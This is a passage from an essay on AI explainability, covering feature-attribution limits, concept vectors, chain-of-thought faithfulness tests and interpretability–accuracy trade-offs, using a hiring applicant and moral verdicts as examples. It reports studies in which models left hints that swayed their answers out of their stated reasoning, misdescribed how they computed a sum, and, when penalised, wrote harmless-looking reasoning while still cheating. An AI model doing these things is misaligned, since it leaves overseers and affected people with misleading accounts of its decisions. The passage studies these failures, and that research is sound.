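The two bike classifiers with identical SHAP values are a simple example of a general result. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that are *complete* and *linear*. A method is complete if its values add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, as 0.30 and 0.40 did. It is linear if each input gets the value it would have had alone whenever the inputs don't interact. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which people often cite as reasons to trust these methods.

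Suppose someone uses the values to decide whether a model's output is sensitive to small changes in a certain input. *Sensitivity* is the chance of saying yes when it is, and *specificity* is the chance of saying no when it isn't. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for each, a total of 1. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any complete and linear method, and for any class of models about as flexible as neural networks,

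specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

In the worst case, then, the values are no better than a coin flip. The proof shows how to construct a model that combines any behavior near the input with any value the method might report. This is possible because the value also depends on how the model behaves far from the input, near the baseline. An input with a value of zero may therefore matter a great deal, and raising an input with a positive value may lower the output.

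Bilodeau and colleagues also tested these methods on eight standard datasets, because a worst-case theorem doesn't show that they fail on ordinary networks. SHAP and integrated gradients were about as accurate as guessing, both at predicting whether raising an input would raise the output and at predicting whether the input made much difference. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME could do better on simple tables of data, but no method clearly beat guessing on images.

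Their alternative is to decide exactly what one wants to know and then query the model many times, which is again change impact analysis. Speith gave this method a minus for fidelity and some gradient methods a plus, but querying the system is more faithful if the question is what it would have done with different facts.

Agreement among several attribution methods is weak confirmation of their results if the methods all satisfy the usual axioms. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) points out that such methods tend to produce similar values.

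In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) give a computer-checked proof that when two inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of inputs by importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable when developers retrain it, and free of ties. For example, if a postcode and a university carry nearly the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on the postcode, and another an equally accurate network that relies on the university. In a survey of 77 public datasets, 68 per cent had rankings that were unstable in this way. Averaging over at least 25 retrained models makes the ranking much steadier, but it then reports ties.

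This matters less when explaining a single decision. If the hiring system that rejected April relied on her postcode, an explanation that names the postcode is correct, even if the next version relies on something else. But if April moves house before applying again, the retrained system may mark her down for her university instead. The ranking is also a poor basis for judging whether such systems discriminate in general, because either postcode or university could be a proxy for race.

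### What a concept vector really measures

TCAV avoids some of these problems because it uses the network's internal activity, but correlation still causes trouble. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, found that a vector for one concept can also encode another, so a vector labelled "striped" might partly mean "red". A vector's meaning can also depend on where the concept appears in the example pictures, and vectors from different layers may have different effects on the output. They recommend testing several layers and checking whether related concepts have become entangled, but don't conclude that people should stop using TCAV.

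Entanglement is a particular risk with moral concepts. In most descriptions of people acting without permission, somebody also gets hurt or loses something. A vector labelled "without permission" could therefore largely represent harm, and developers could mistake a high TCAV score for evidence that the classifier takes consent into account.

Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026), in *ICON decomposition*, provide the clearest evidence that this kind of mistake happens. They trained a skin-cancer classifier on images without one artefact, the rim of a microscope lens, so it can't have learned to rely on the rim. Then they audited it with images in which the rim often appeared alongside melanoma. Two methods based on concept vectors, including the original one, still gave the rim substantial importance because they were picking up a correlation in the audit images.

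ICON, the alternative that Rane and colleagues propose, considers all the concepts together. It divides up the variation in a layer's activity and gives any shared portion to the concept that contributes most. It assigned the rim less than 1 per cent in the last two layers. It also reports how much of the variation none of the concepts explains, which can help auditors notice that they have left something out. In simulations where the right answer was known, its error in the last layer before the output was 0.22, compared with 0.39 for the best of seven other methods, on a scale where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement. That is a clear improvement, but 0.22 is still a large error if somebody's job depends on the audit.

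Collecting more data solves only part of the problem. Wenkmann and Garreau (2025), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, found that the variance of a concept vector is roughly inversely proportional to the number of random examples. But a steady vector can still measure harm instead of permission. On this evidence, TCAV's plus for fidelity should be a question mark, at least until someone has checked the chosen concept against the ones that usually accompany it. Its double plus for assessability also looks generous, because an auditor who asks about the right concept can still get an answer about a different one.

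### Which inputs mattered, and why they should

Most of these studies used images or tables of data, so applying their results to moral verdicts involves some guesswork. The safest way to use outside methods is to identify inputs that may have affected a decision with LIME, SHAP or a heatmap, then change those inputs and see what happens. This can establish which inputs mattered, which is nearly all anyone needs to know for some moral questions. If April's ranking rises when a tester changes only her race, the system has treated her unfairly, regardless of how it works internally.

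The tests of the bike verdict show that "without asking" mattered, but not what the classifier took from the phrase. Nicolson and colleagues say that even a faithful saliency map shows where the network focused but not what it focused on. The classifier may have learned something about permission, or only that people often write "without asking" when they are complaining. To help tell which, a tester could add that she had told him to use the bike whenever he liked. If the score stays at 0.90, the classifier is responding to the words and not to a lack of permission.

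If the score falls as it should, and falls again when he needs the bike to fetch a doctor, the tester has good evidence that permission and emergencies influence the verdict. She still has no explanation of why permission should matter, because the classifier learned to reproduce people's judgements, and those people may never have given their reasons. She could supply a reason herself, such as that owners have a right to decide who uses their things. That may justify the verdict very well, but to present it as the classifier's own reason, she would have to show that the scores depend on ownership in other cases too, such as when the bike is his and someone had borrowed it from him.

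## Do the moral reasons that language models state reflect how they decide?

The bike classifier can only produce a score, but a language model will also give a reason. It might answer that taking the bike was wrong because it belonged to her and she hadn't agreed to lend it. Many models write a chain of thought before they answer, so nobody has to extract a reason afterwards.

People can understand the moral reasons that language models state because the models learn from human writing and feedback, and readers often prefer these reasons to ones written by people. But this training is not based on whether a stated reason influenced the verdict, so researchers have to test that separately. They can add something to the question that could sway the answer and check whether the stated reasoning mentions it, edit the reasoning to see whether the answer changes, or try to read the answer from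 the network's internal activity before the reasoning starts.

### Planting a hint

Suppose a model answers C to a multiple-choice question, but switches to B when someone adds that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The professor's opinion changed the model's answer, so an explanation of the new answer that doesn't mention it leaves out something important.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews the results of such tests. In 2023 Miles Turpin and colleagues ordered the options in a prompt so that the right one was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often picked the option in that position, and their detailed arguments for it never mentioned the pattern. In 2025 researchers ran similar tests on models trained to reason at length. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned a planted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1's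 about 39%.

Mehta's *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) tested 11 models available in December 2025 on general-knowledge questions, with hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The models' reasoning mentioned the hint in 20.7% of trials. The rate was 2.0% for GPT-5.2 and 48.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference.

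The 20.7% figure covers every trial, including those in which the model ignored the hint and answered correctly. Leaving out a hint that had no effect isn't misleading, so the figure overstates the problem. Mehta also asked the models afterwards whether they had noticed any hints, and they nearly always said yes. He concludes that they had noticed the hints and left them out, but models may say yes to such a leading question even if they hadn't noticed a hint.

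Ordering the models to report hints raised the reporting rate to 100%. But in a control experiment, they reported hints in 68.2% of questions that had none, and the instruction lowered accuracy by 15.9 percentage points. Mehta detected reports by searching for words such as "hint", so an answer saying "I see no hints" would count as a report. This may have inflated both rates.

The models followed hints about what a user believed more often than any other kind of hint, and mentioned them least often. This matters particularly for moral advice, because people who ask for it often reveal what they hope to hear.

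An auditor could run the same kind of test on April's application by changing only the details that reveal her race. If her ranking changes but the stated reasons mention only her grades, the explanation leaves out what she most needs to know, which is that her race affected her ranking.

### Editing the reasoning

If a model gives the same answer after someone deletes its reasoning, it probably didn't need that reasoning. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) tested five small models from the 2024 Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families on four tasks, including judging whether a social interaction was acceptable. Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed at most 20% of answers in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task. Both exceptions were on a task about sports.

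The models changed their answers more often when the researchers inserted misleading reasoning instead. On a task about spotting anachronisms, misleading reasoning changed more than half of every model's answers, although reasoning did little to improve accuracy on that task. A model may therefore follow a bad argument it is given even when it didn't need to write out its own reasoning. Testers who only insert errors could easily overestimate how much a model normally relies on the reasoning it writes.

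Deleting a step can also mislead. In one example from Barez and colleagues, a model gives the square root of 144 as 12 even after someone removes the step "144 = 12 × 12". The step may have played no part, or the model may have switched to a second way of reaching the answer once the step was gone. Testers face the same difficulty if April's race and her grades would each have been enough to put her last. If the answer does change, the cause may be that the edited text is unlike anything the model would write.

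### Reading the answer before the reasoning starts

Cox and colleagues also looked inside the same models. They recorded the activity in each network just after the words "Let's think step by step:", before it had written any reasoning. They then averaged the recordings for questions that the model went on to answer "yes", and did the same for "no". The difference between the averages gives a direction

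*w* = *μ*(yes) − *μ*(no)

The score for a new question with activity *x* is cos(*x*, *w*), which is high when *x* points the same way as *w*. A high score predicts that the model will end up answering "yes".

The researchers scored the early predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen "yes" question scores higher than a randomly chosen "no" question. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. On the social acceptability task, the predictions scored between 0.993 and 0.998 for every model. Writing out the reasoning made four of the five models slightly less accurate on that task. On logical deduction, where reasoning often helped a great deal, the predictions were much weaker, at 0.69 to 0.88.

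Cox and colleagues then pushed each network's activity along *w* as it wrote. This changed answers more often than equally strong pushes in unrelated directions. Sometimes the reasoning changed to fit the new answer, as when a model claimed that Lionel Messi is a basketball player. In other cases the premises stayed true but the conclusion no longer followed from them. They kept pushing while the model wrote its final answer, so they may have partly changed the answer directly rather than only through the reasoning.

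A model's stated reasons can be true even if it reached its answer before writing them. A person can see at once that kicking a dog is wrong because it would hurt the dog, and only afterwards put that into words. Similarly, a model's internal activity might reflect the harm before the model writes anything. Its text would then be a report on earlier processing, and readers can't tell from the text alone whether that report is accurate. Models seem most likely to answer before writing their reasons when a moral question is short and familiar, because they can answer it without written reasoning.

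These were small models without special training in reasoning. Cox and colleagues also tried one reasoning model, and had some success in reading its answer early but little in changing it.

### Why Barez and colleagues say chain of thought is not explainability

Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a chain of thought to be a faithful explanation:

- Each step is relevant, so that altering it can alter the answer.
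- The answer depends on the stated reasoning and not on some other factor.
- The reasoning is complete, meaning that it includes every critical factor.
- The reasoning is sound by the standards of the subject, such as logic or law.

Soundness doesn't belong on this list, because a biased hiring model that accurately reported its bias would give a faithful explanation of bad reasoning. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, since a model can itself reason badly, but they then call all four conditions jointly necessary.

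The other three conditions are reasonable, and chains of thought violate them in several ways besides omitting hints. A model may write that the longest side of a triangle is 16 and then use the correct figure, 13, without comment, so some of the reasoning must have happened outside the text. Researchers who traced Claude 3.5 Haiku's internal activity as it added 36 and 59 found that it relied partly on something like a lookup table of approximate sums. When asked how it had done the calculation, it described the school method of adding the digits and carrying the one.

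Barez and colleagues suspect that such gaps are hard to avoid because a network processes many things in parallel, while a chain of thought is a single sequence of words that can describe only part of that processing. Much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

They also had GPT-4o classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025 to estimate how often researchers ignore the problem. They found that 21.7% of the papers relied on the chain of thought being a true account of the model's processing. Among papers on medical AI, 14 out of 35 did.

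Barez and colleagues reach a more moderate conclusion than their title suggests. They reject treating a chain of thought as an explanation without checking it by other means, but they accept that it is useful for monitoring a model, since incomplete text may still reveal a harmful plan. They also discuss the view that a model needs to write out intermediate steps on hard problems, which would make the text part of the process that produces the answer. This view fits the difference between logic and social acceptability in the experiment by Cox and colleagues.

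One objection is that people rationalise too, and we don't scan their brains to check their reasons. Barez and colleagues reply that we can cross-examine people in critical jobs and check their answers against documents, and that we may inspect a network in ways that would be wrong with a person. They add that training can teach a model to produce text that doesn't reflect its processing. In an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues, models penalised for suspicious reasoning learned to write harmless-looking reasoning while still cheating at the task. The point about training matters most for moral explanations, because developers who reward respectable moral reasons may get more of them without changing how the model reaches its verdicts.

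### Can a faithful explanation leave out the hint?

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply to an earlier version of that paper. They argue that leaving out a hint shows only that an explanation is incomplete. The rest may still accurately describe how the model reached its answer, and any short account of a complicated process has to leave things out.

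The study tested three small models, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 3 4B, and repeated parts of the work on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 32B. When a hint changed a small model's answer, the model's reasoning omitted the hint at least 80% of the time. But in many of those cases, replacing the reasoning with dots changed the answer again, so the reasoning had affected the answer.

They also generated 128 responses to each question to test whether a model would mention the hint if given more attempts. When the hint was a professor's opinion, the probability that at least one of 16 responses mentioned it was nearly 0.9 for Gemma but below 0.5 for both Llama models. When the hint was a formatting tag or a pattern of black squares, more attempts made little difference for any of the three models.

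Their most informative test separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. Let *x* be the question and *c* the reasoning that the model writes for it. Let *xₕ* be the question with the hint added and *cₕ* the reasoning written for that version, and let *p* be the probability of the hinted answer. Averaged over many questions,

direct effect = *p*(*xₕ*, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = *p*(*x*, *cₕ*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

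Suppose the probability is normally 0.10. It rises to 0.30 if the tester adds the hint but keeps the old reasoning, and to 0.40 if the tester removes the hint but pastes in the reasoning written with the hint present. The direct effect is 0.20 and the indirect effect is 0.30. Zaman and Srivastava found indirect effects clearly different from zero in every small-model test with the professor hint, even though the reasoning never mentioned the professor. This is good evidence that such reasoning affects the model's answer.

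This is less reassuring in a moral case. Suppose the hint is April's race. A model might dwell on the gaps in her work history because she is Black, and then rank her last because of those gaps. The indirect effect would be large, since the reasoning lowered her ranking. But the reasoning would never mention race, so April couldn't use it to tell whether the decision was fair, and omitting the decisive factor would harm her as much as a false statement would.

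The results from repeated sampling are more useful to auditors than to April. She receives only one explanation, so it doesn't help her that another fifteen might have included what influenced the decision. An auditor who can generate hundreds of explanations may find it, at least for influences that models sometimes mention.

One technical weakness is that the automated judge often reported mentions of the hint that weren't there and missed ones that were (36% precision, 31% recall). Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated the tests that corrupt or remove the reasoning, using only chains that contained none of the hint's words, and their findings held. In the November 2026 version of their paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness, but still consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Both sides recommend causal tests like the one above.

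### Thirteen models on Kohlberg's ladder

Most of these tests used questions with a correct answer. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied moral dilemmas instead, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's scale. Its six stages classify people by how they justify a choice. People at the lowest stages want to avoid punishment or get something in return. Those at the middle stages appeal to other people's expectations and to rules, and those at the highest appeal to abstract principles such as human rights.

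The researchers gave six dilemmas to 13 models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1. In one dilemma, a man called Heinz must decide whether to steal a drug that could save his wife. The researchers posed each dilemma in three ways: plainly, with an instruction to reason step by step, and with an instruction to answer as a moral philosopher. Another language model then assigned a stage to each of more than 600 responses.

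| Kohlberg stage | Models' responses | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | about 5% |
| 2 | 1% | about 10% |
| 3 | 3% | about 15% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
| 5 | 55% | about 15% |
| 6 | 31% | about 5% |

The top two stages account for 86% of the models' responses. Kasat and colleagues suggest that training has taught models to talk like people with mature moral judgement without going through the development that normally leads to it. They call this "moral ventriloquism".

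The scale is a poor test of that suggestion. There is no obvious reason why a model should go through the same stages as a growing child, or end up where the average adult does. A philosophy lecturer might sincerely give stage 5 answers to all six dilemmas. As Kasat and colleagues acknowledge, developers also reward talk of rights and principles, so high scores may show only that models were trained to use language that the scale rates highly. The models' responses to different dilemmas were at similar stages, and Kasat and colleagues describe them as indistinguishable, but the choices varied a good deal. Nearly all responses favoured breaking the rule in the trolley case and following it in a case about a doctor telling the truth.

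The judges GPT-4, Claude Sonnet and Llama 3 roughly agreed with one another, giving average stages between 5.35 and 5.47. But Kasat and colleagues didn't compare them with human raters, and the judges may all score lofty language too highly.

Some of the figures also conflict. The researchers measure the gap between models and people by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. One chart shows a range of about 0.20 to 0.76 across the models, while another shows every model above 0.60, with an average of 0.71. Calculating the divergence from the percentages in the table gives only about 0.36, although averaging over separate models can produce a higher figure than pooling them. The table also puts 10% of responses at stage 4, but a chart shows that stage in only two models, at about 11% each, which would be less than 2% of all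 responses. These conflicts make the size of the gap unreliable, but they don't reverse the main finding that models mostly use the language of principles.

Kasat and colleagues' most relevant result for fidelity is that some models' choices seemed not to match their reasons. The mismatch was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, although reasons and choices were fairly strongly associated overall. To measure this, the researchers had to decide which choices belong with which of Kohlberg's stages of moral reasoning, and one of their charts treats breaking the rule as the principled option. But Kohlberg's stages classify arguments, not choices, and people can have principled reasons for keeping a promise. It would be better to check whether each argument supports the choice that follows it. If it doesn't, something other than the argument presumably determined the choice.

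### The same verdict for different reasons

*Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik et al., 2026) compared the reasons that people and models give for their moral verdicts. Three people judged each of 500 short moral scenarios selected from an existing benchmark. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 agreed with the majority verdict 88 to 89% of the time.

Their reasons differed more. In one scenario, somebody asks, "Aren't you supposed to pay with cash at the toll booth?" and the driver answers, "No because I stole this car." All the people and models rejected this excuse, but two of the three people marked it as irrelevant to the duty to pay, while every model marked it as morally wrong. Across the excuses, people most often chose "irrelevant", while the three leading models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time. These models also cited promise-keeping much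 less often than people did.

The study measures agreement about reasons on a scale from 0 to 1. Where annotators could pick several principles, the score is the number of principles both picked divided by the number at least one of them picked. If one annotator cites harm and honesty and the other cites harm and respect, the score is one third.

| Type of reason | Between people | Between people and models | Between the three leading models |
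|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, everyday wrongs | 0.42 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| Principles, duties and excuses | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| What is wrong with the excuse | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.77 |
| Reason about what someone deserves | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

People's reasons were only slightly more similar to each other's than to the models'. The leading models, however, are notably similar to each other. A hospital that asked three of them for independent opinions on a moral question might get the same opinion from all three.

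Machidon and colleagues say they didn't test what caused the models' verdicts, so a model that cites theft where people cite irrelevance may be reporting its own reason accurately. But the study does show that we can infer little about the reason behind a verdict from the fact that it is correct. The human reasons came from a pool of five annotators with broadly Central European backgrounds, and another group might have given different ones.

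### Moral theories inside the network

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, tried to connect stated moral reasons with internal activity. They had models answer 1,200 moral questions in four written steps. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five theories: Kantian duty, utilitarianism, virtue ethics and two theories based on agreement between people. In GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B, the leading theory changed from one step to the next more than half the time. But the leading theory often had only about 35 points, so many of these switches may be small changes of emphasis.

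The researchers could examine the internal activity of the Llama and Qwen models, both from 2024. They trained a simple classifier to predict the division of points from this activity at the end of each step. Its error was 17 to 22% lower than that of a baseline given only the step number, so the activity carries some information about the theory in use. This doesn't show that the theory influenced the verdict, because one would expect the activity to reflect the words the model had just written.

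Changing the models' activity could have provided stronger evidence, but the results were mixed. Qwen's answers were 2.8 percentage points more accurate when its reasoning kept to one theory, and the intervention widened this gap to 4.0 points. In Llama, the same kind of intervention removed a gap of 1.3 points. Huang and colleagues ran the altered models at lower numerical precision than the originals, which could have affected the results.

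The reported "faithfulness" scores are low, at about 0.19, but the term here refers to whether each switch between theories was justified, not whether the text matches how the model decided.

### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (2025) is the largest attempt to grade moral reasoning itself. For each of its 1,000 dilemmas, experts in moral philosophy wrote a list of criteria, such as identifying everyone with a stake in the decision. An automated judge checks which criteria a model's analysis meets.

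Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the benchmark's scores make models look worse than they are. On a sample of 100 dilemmas, analyses by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored between 68 and 72%. When Zhu and Lazar asked the same models to write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had, the models' lists covered 84 to 89% of the philosophers' criteria. They found that 44% of the philosophers' lists broke the benchmark's rule about generality. Rewriting those lists to comply raised the models' scores by an average of 18.4 points.

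The higher figures are also weak evidence of good judgement, because Llama 3.2 3B, a tiny model by current standards, covered 81% of the philosophers' points by the same method. Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) add in *Position* that a model can earn marks on the benchmark by mentioning a consideration without using it in its reasoning.

The most useful finding about fidelity is that models' analyses often leave out considerations that the models can identify when asked for a list. A consideration may therefore have affected the verdict even if the analysis omits it. Nor does mentioning a consideration prove that it affected the verdict.

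The newest models in these studies are Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, so the percentages don't cover models released in the second half of 2026.

### When stating a reason changes what a model does

*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) provides the clearest evidence that moral reasoning can affect a model's decisions. The study put models under pressure to act against their own moral judgement. Before choosing, a model either reasoned about what was at stake or did a task unrelated to morality. In Llama 3.1, the weight on the wrong action after moral reasoning was about 30% of its level after the unrelated task. In OLMo-3 it was about 72%, even though a length limit cut off most of that model's reasoning before it finished. Naming the moral rule alone produced roughly a third of the effect on OLMo-3.

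In this experiment, writing about morality changed the decision, so the text was more than an excuse added afterwards. The experiment doesn't show that each stated reason mattered, or that the text included every reason that did. Deliberation also doesn't necessarily make verdicts dependable. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that explicit reasoning made verdicts only slightly more stable.

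A stated reason still has an advantage over a heatmap because it makes a claim definite enough to test. If a model writes that it ranked April last because of a two-year gap in her work history, an auditor can fill the gap and run the application again. April can't do this with the explanation alone, so whoever gives her the model's reasons should also tell her whether anyone has tested them.

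## Does explainability cost performance?

Suppose the company that sells the ward robot warns the hospital that a robot able to explain itself will perform worse. Robbins similarly claims that requiring explanations from AI in general would "trade off the power of AI in terms of performance". The hospital should ask what the company means by performance. The robot might estimate patients' needs less accurately, or cost more to build and run. It might complete fewer errands because its moral principles forbid some shortcuts. Or the nurses who read its explanations might make worse decisions. These are separate problems, and the evidence for them differs a great deal.

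### Three rules against 130 factors

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that interpretable models are not necessarily less accurate. She disputes the common view that the most accurate models are too complicated for people to understand. DARPA, the US defence research agency, illustrated that view with a chart on which methods become less accurate as they become easier to explain, but Rudin points out that the chart was not based on data. Her argument is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of past offences.

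Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial score that US courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. It draws on more than 130 factors. A program called CORELS learned three rules from Florida records that predict about equally well. They predict an arrest within two years for

- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three past offences
- anyone with more than three past offences.

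CORELS looks for the list of rules that minimises

share of training cases misclassified + *λ* × number of rules

If *λ* is 0.01, an extra rule must correct at least 1 per cent of the cases to be included. A defendant can check the resulting list against his own record, and anyone can see that it treats young men and young women differently and object to that. Long questionnaires are also more likely to contain mistakes. If clerks mistype 1 per cent of entries, the chance of at least one mistake in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73 per cent.

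Experts designed COMPAS by hand, so matching it doesn't show that three rules can match the best opaque model. Rudin also cites better evidence from studies in which standard and interpretable learning methods predicted reoffending about equally well. But a new arrest depends on many things that aren't in any dataset, so this may be a problem where no method can do much better than a short list of rules.

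Rudin adds that a readable model can improve accuracy over the course of a project. When she worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed dataset. But reading the models let the team find errors in the data and false assumptions about it. Correcting these improved the predictions significantly, a benefit that benchmarks with fixed data can't measure.

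### The pneumonia study

The system that rated asthmatics as less likely to die of pneumonia came from a mid-1990s study to identify low-risk patients whom doctors could treat at home. The neural networks were the most accurate, scoring 0.86 against 0.77 for logistic regression, a simple weighted sum. The score is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random patient who survived. The researchers chose logistic regression anyway, because a rule-learning program had picked up the asthma pattern from the same data. The network had probably learned it too, and nobody could tell what else it had learned. Asthmatics also tended to seek care sooner, which Caruana (2017), in *Transparent ML*, gives as a second likely cause of the pattern, besides closer monitoring in hospital.

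At that point the trade-off was real. In 2015, Caruana, Lou and colleagues, in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, tried to remove it with *additive models*, which calculate

score = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *fₙ*(*xₙ*)

Each *f* is a curve showing how one feature, such as age, changes the score, and *β*₀ is a constant. Some versions add terms for pairs of features. A plain additive model, like the linear fit to the bike sentence, can't represent taking without asking, because that combines two features. A pair term can represent it, but pair terms would still miss an exception for emergencies, which involves three features. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models perform worse on data where combinations of three or more features dominate.

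On records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, the additive models did slightly better than the opaque ones:

| Model | Readable? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 |
| Additive model | Yes | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | No | 0.846 |
| Boosted trees (each correcting the last) | No | 0.849 |

These figures aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, since logistic regression scored 0.77 there and 0.84 here. But they show that a hospital could have a model that was both good and interpretable.

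In the curves, chest pain and heart disease also appeared to lower the risk of death, a pattern the rule-learning program had not found. A talk abstract, AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, explains that doctors can repair such a model by editing it. Editing the model to treat asthma as dangerous would probably lower its measured accuracy, because asthmatics in the records died less often. A hospital that chose by measured accuracy alone would then pick the unedited model, even though it is more dangerous for patients.

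### Newer models for tables

Rudin's claim is harder to defend now because opaque models for tables have improved. *Tabular foundation models* train in advance on a great many other tables before they see the one in question. *TabAbax* (2026) ranks 99 methods on the 51 datasets of a benchmark called TabArena, using Elo ratings, as in chess. As *Xiaomi-TabLDM* (2026) explains, the gap between two ratings determines the expected chance that one method beats the other. For a gap of Δ points, that chance is

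1 / (1 + 10^(−Δ/400))

The explainable boosting machine (EBM) is a widely used additive model with terms for pairs of features. For each method, the last column below gives the share of its error that the best method on each dataset avoided, averaged across datasets.

| Method | Elo | Chance of beating EBM | Avoidable error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1957 | 98% | 4.4% |
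| LightGBM (boosted trees) | 1411 | 71% | 17.1% |
| EBM | 1254 | – | 20.6% |
| Linear model | 988 | 18% | 33.8% |

EBM is not far behind boosted trees, which were among the strongest methods for tabular data when Rudin wrote, but it almost always loses to the best foundation model. In the original *TabArena* (2025) ranking, the leading method was 277 Elo points ahead of EBM, and by November 2026 the lead had grown to 703. Elo counts a narrow win the same as a large one, so the difference on a particular hospital's data could still be negligible, and the hospital would have to measure it to find out.

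Additive models did better in older comparisons. *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (Doohan, Kook and Burke, 2025) reviewed 143 papers covering 430 datasets and found that neither type of model consistently performed better, though neural networks tended to lead on larger datasets. The review's literature search ended in November 2024, before most of the foundation models in the table existed.

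Benchmarks usually test a model on the same kind of data it learned from, but a hospital's patients change. In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) removed regions of data from 40 training sets and tested models on the removed data. Their additive model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM. They chose especially difficult regions with an algorithm, so ordinary changes in data may have less effect.

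Their model includes a term for every pair of features. With 20 features, someone would have to inspect 20 curves and 190 surfaces, so the model is readable only in theory. According to *BAM* (Koike, 2026), the surfaces that EBM and similar models learn are often too irregular to interpret or to check against expert knowledge. Models with Koike's much simpler surfaces came close to the accuracy of ordinary pair models on six datasets, so some of the loss in accuracy may appear only when people require a model they can read in practice.

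*Interpretable by Design Tabular Prediction via In-Context Local Linear Learning* (Eisenberg, Berger and Lindenbaum, 2026) recovers most of the accuracy by combining the two kinds of model. A foundation model selects past cases similar to the new one, and a simple linear formula, fitted using those cases, makes the prediction. Across 386 tests, this was 1.1 percentage points less accurate than the foundation model alone. If a company used it for hiring, April could learn exactly how many points each of her qualifications added, but not why the system compared her with those particular applicants, and that choice might reflect her race.

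### Images and language

Unlike the columns of a table, the pixels of an image have no meaning on their own, so *concept bottleneck models* first score an image for concepts such as "curved beak" and then use those scores to identify a bird's species. Some seem to lose almost no performance by doing this. On most of six datasets, *AnyBottle* (2026) performed as well as the opaque model it learned from.

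But the accuracy may not come from the concepts. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examined this using a standard set of bird photographs. A classifier that received only people's descriptions of each bird identified the species correctly 37.5 per cent of the time. With concept scores from an ordinary image network, accuracy was 72 per cent, but it fell to 43 per cent when each score had to come from a small patch of the photograph. Much of the extra accuracy had come from cues elsewhere in the image. Even with small patches, the model often used the bird's head to score its wings or tail. A moral classifier built this way might score "without permission" highly because someone looked upset, and its accuracy would not reveal the error.

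Making a language model's network itself readable takes more computing power and can reduce the model's ability. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models at OpenAI with most of their weights set to zero, leaving as few as one in a thousand. The part of the network needed for a simple task was about 16 times smaller than in an ordinary model of similar ability. One such part, which decides whether computer code needs a single or double closing quotation mark, has 12 components and 9 connections. But for a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero reduced ability. Gao and colleagues consider such models unlikely ever to match the leading ones, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that training them still takes substantially more computing power.

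Keeping a model's written reasoning readable seems to reduce performance much less. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's R1 model mixed languages while reasoning, and that rewarding it for keeping to one lowered performance slightly. In *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024), Hao and colleagues had GPT-2, a small early model, pass internal activity from one step to the next instead of reasoning in words. On logic puzzles that required searching through many possibilities, it got 97 per cent right, against 77.5 per cent with written reasoning. On school mathematics it did worse, at 34 per cent against 43. Reasoning in words may therefore hurt performance on some problems, though a result from GPT-2 is weak evidence about current models. Readable reasoning also isn't necessarily a true account of how the model decided, as the experiments with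 planted hints showed.

### Computing time and skilled work

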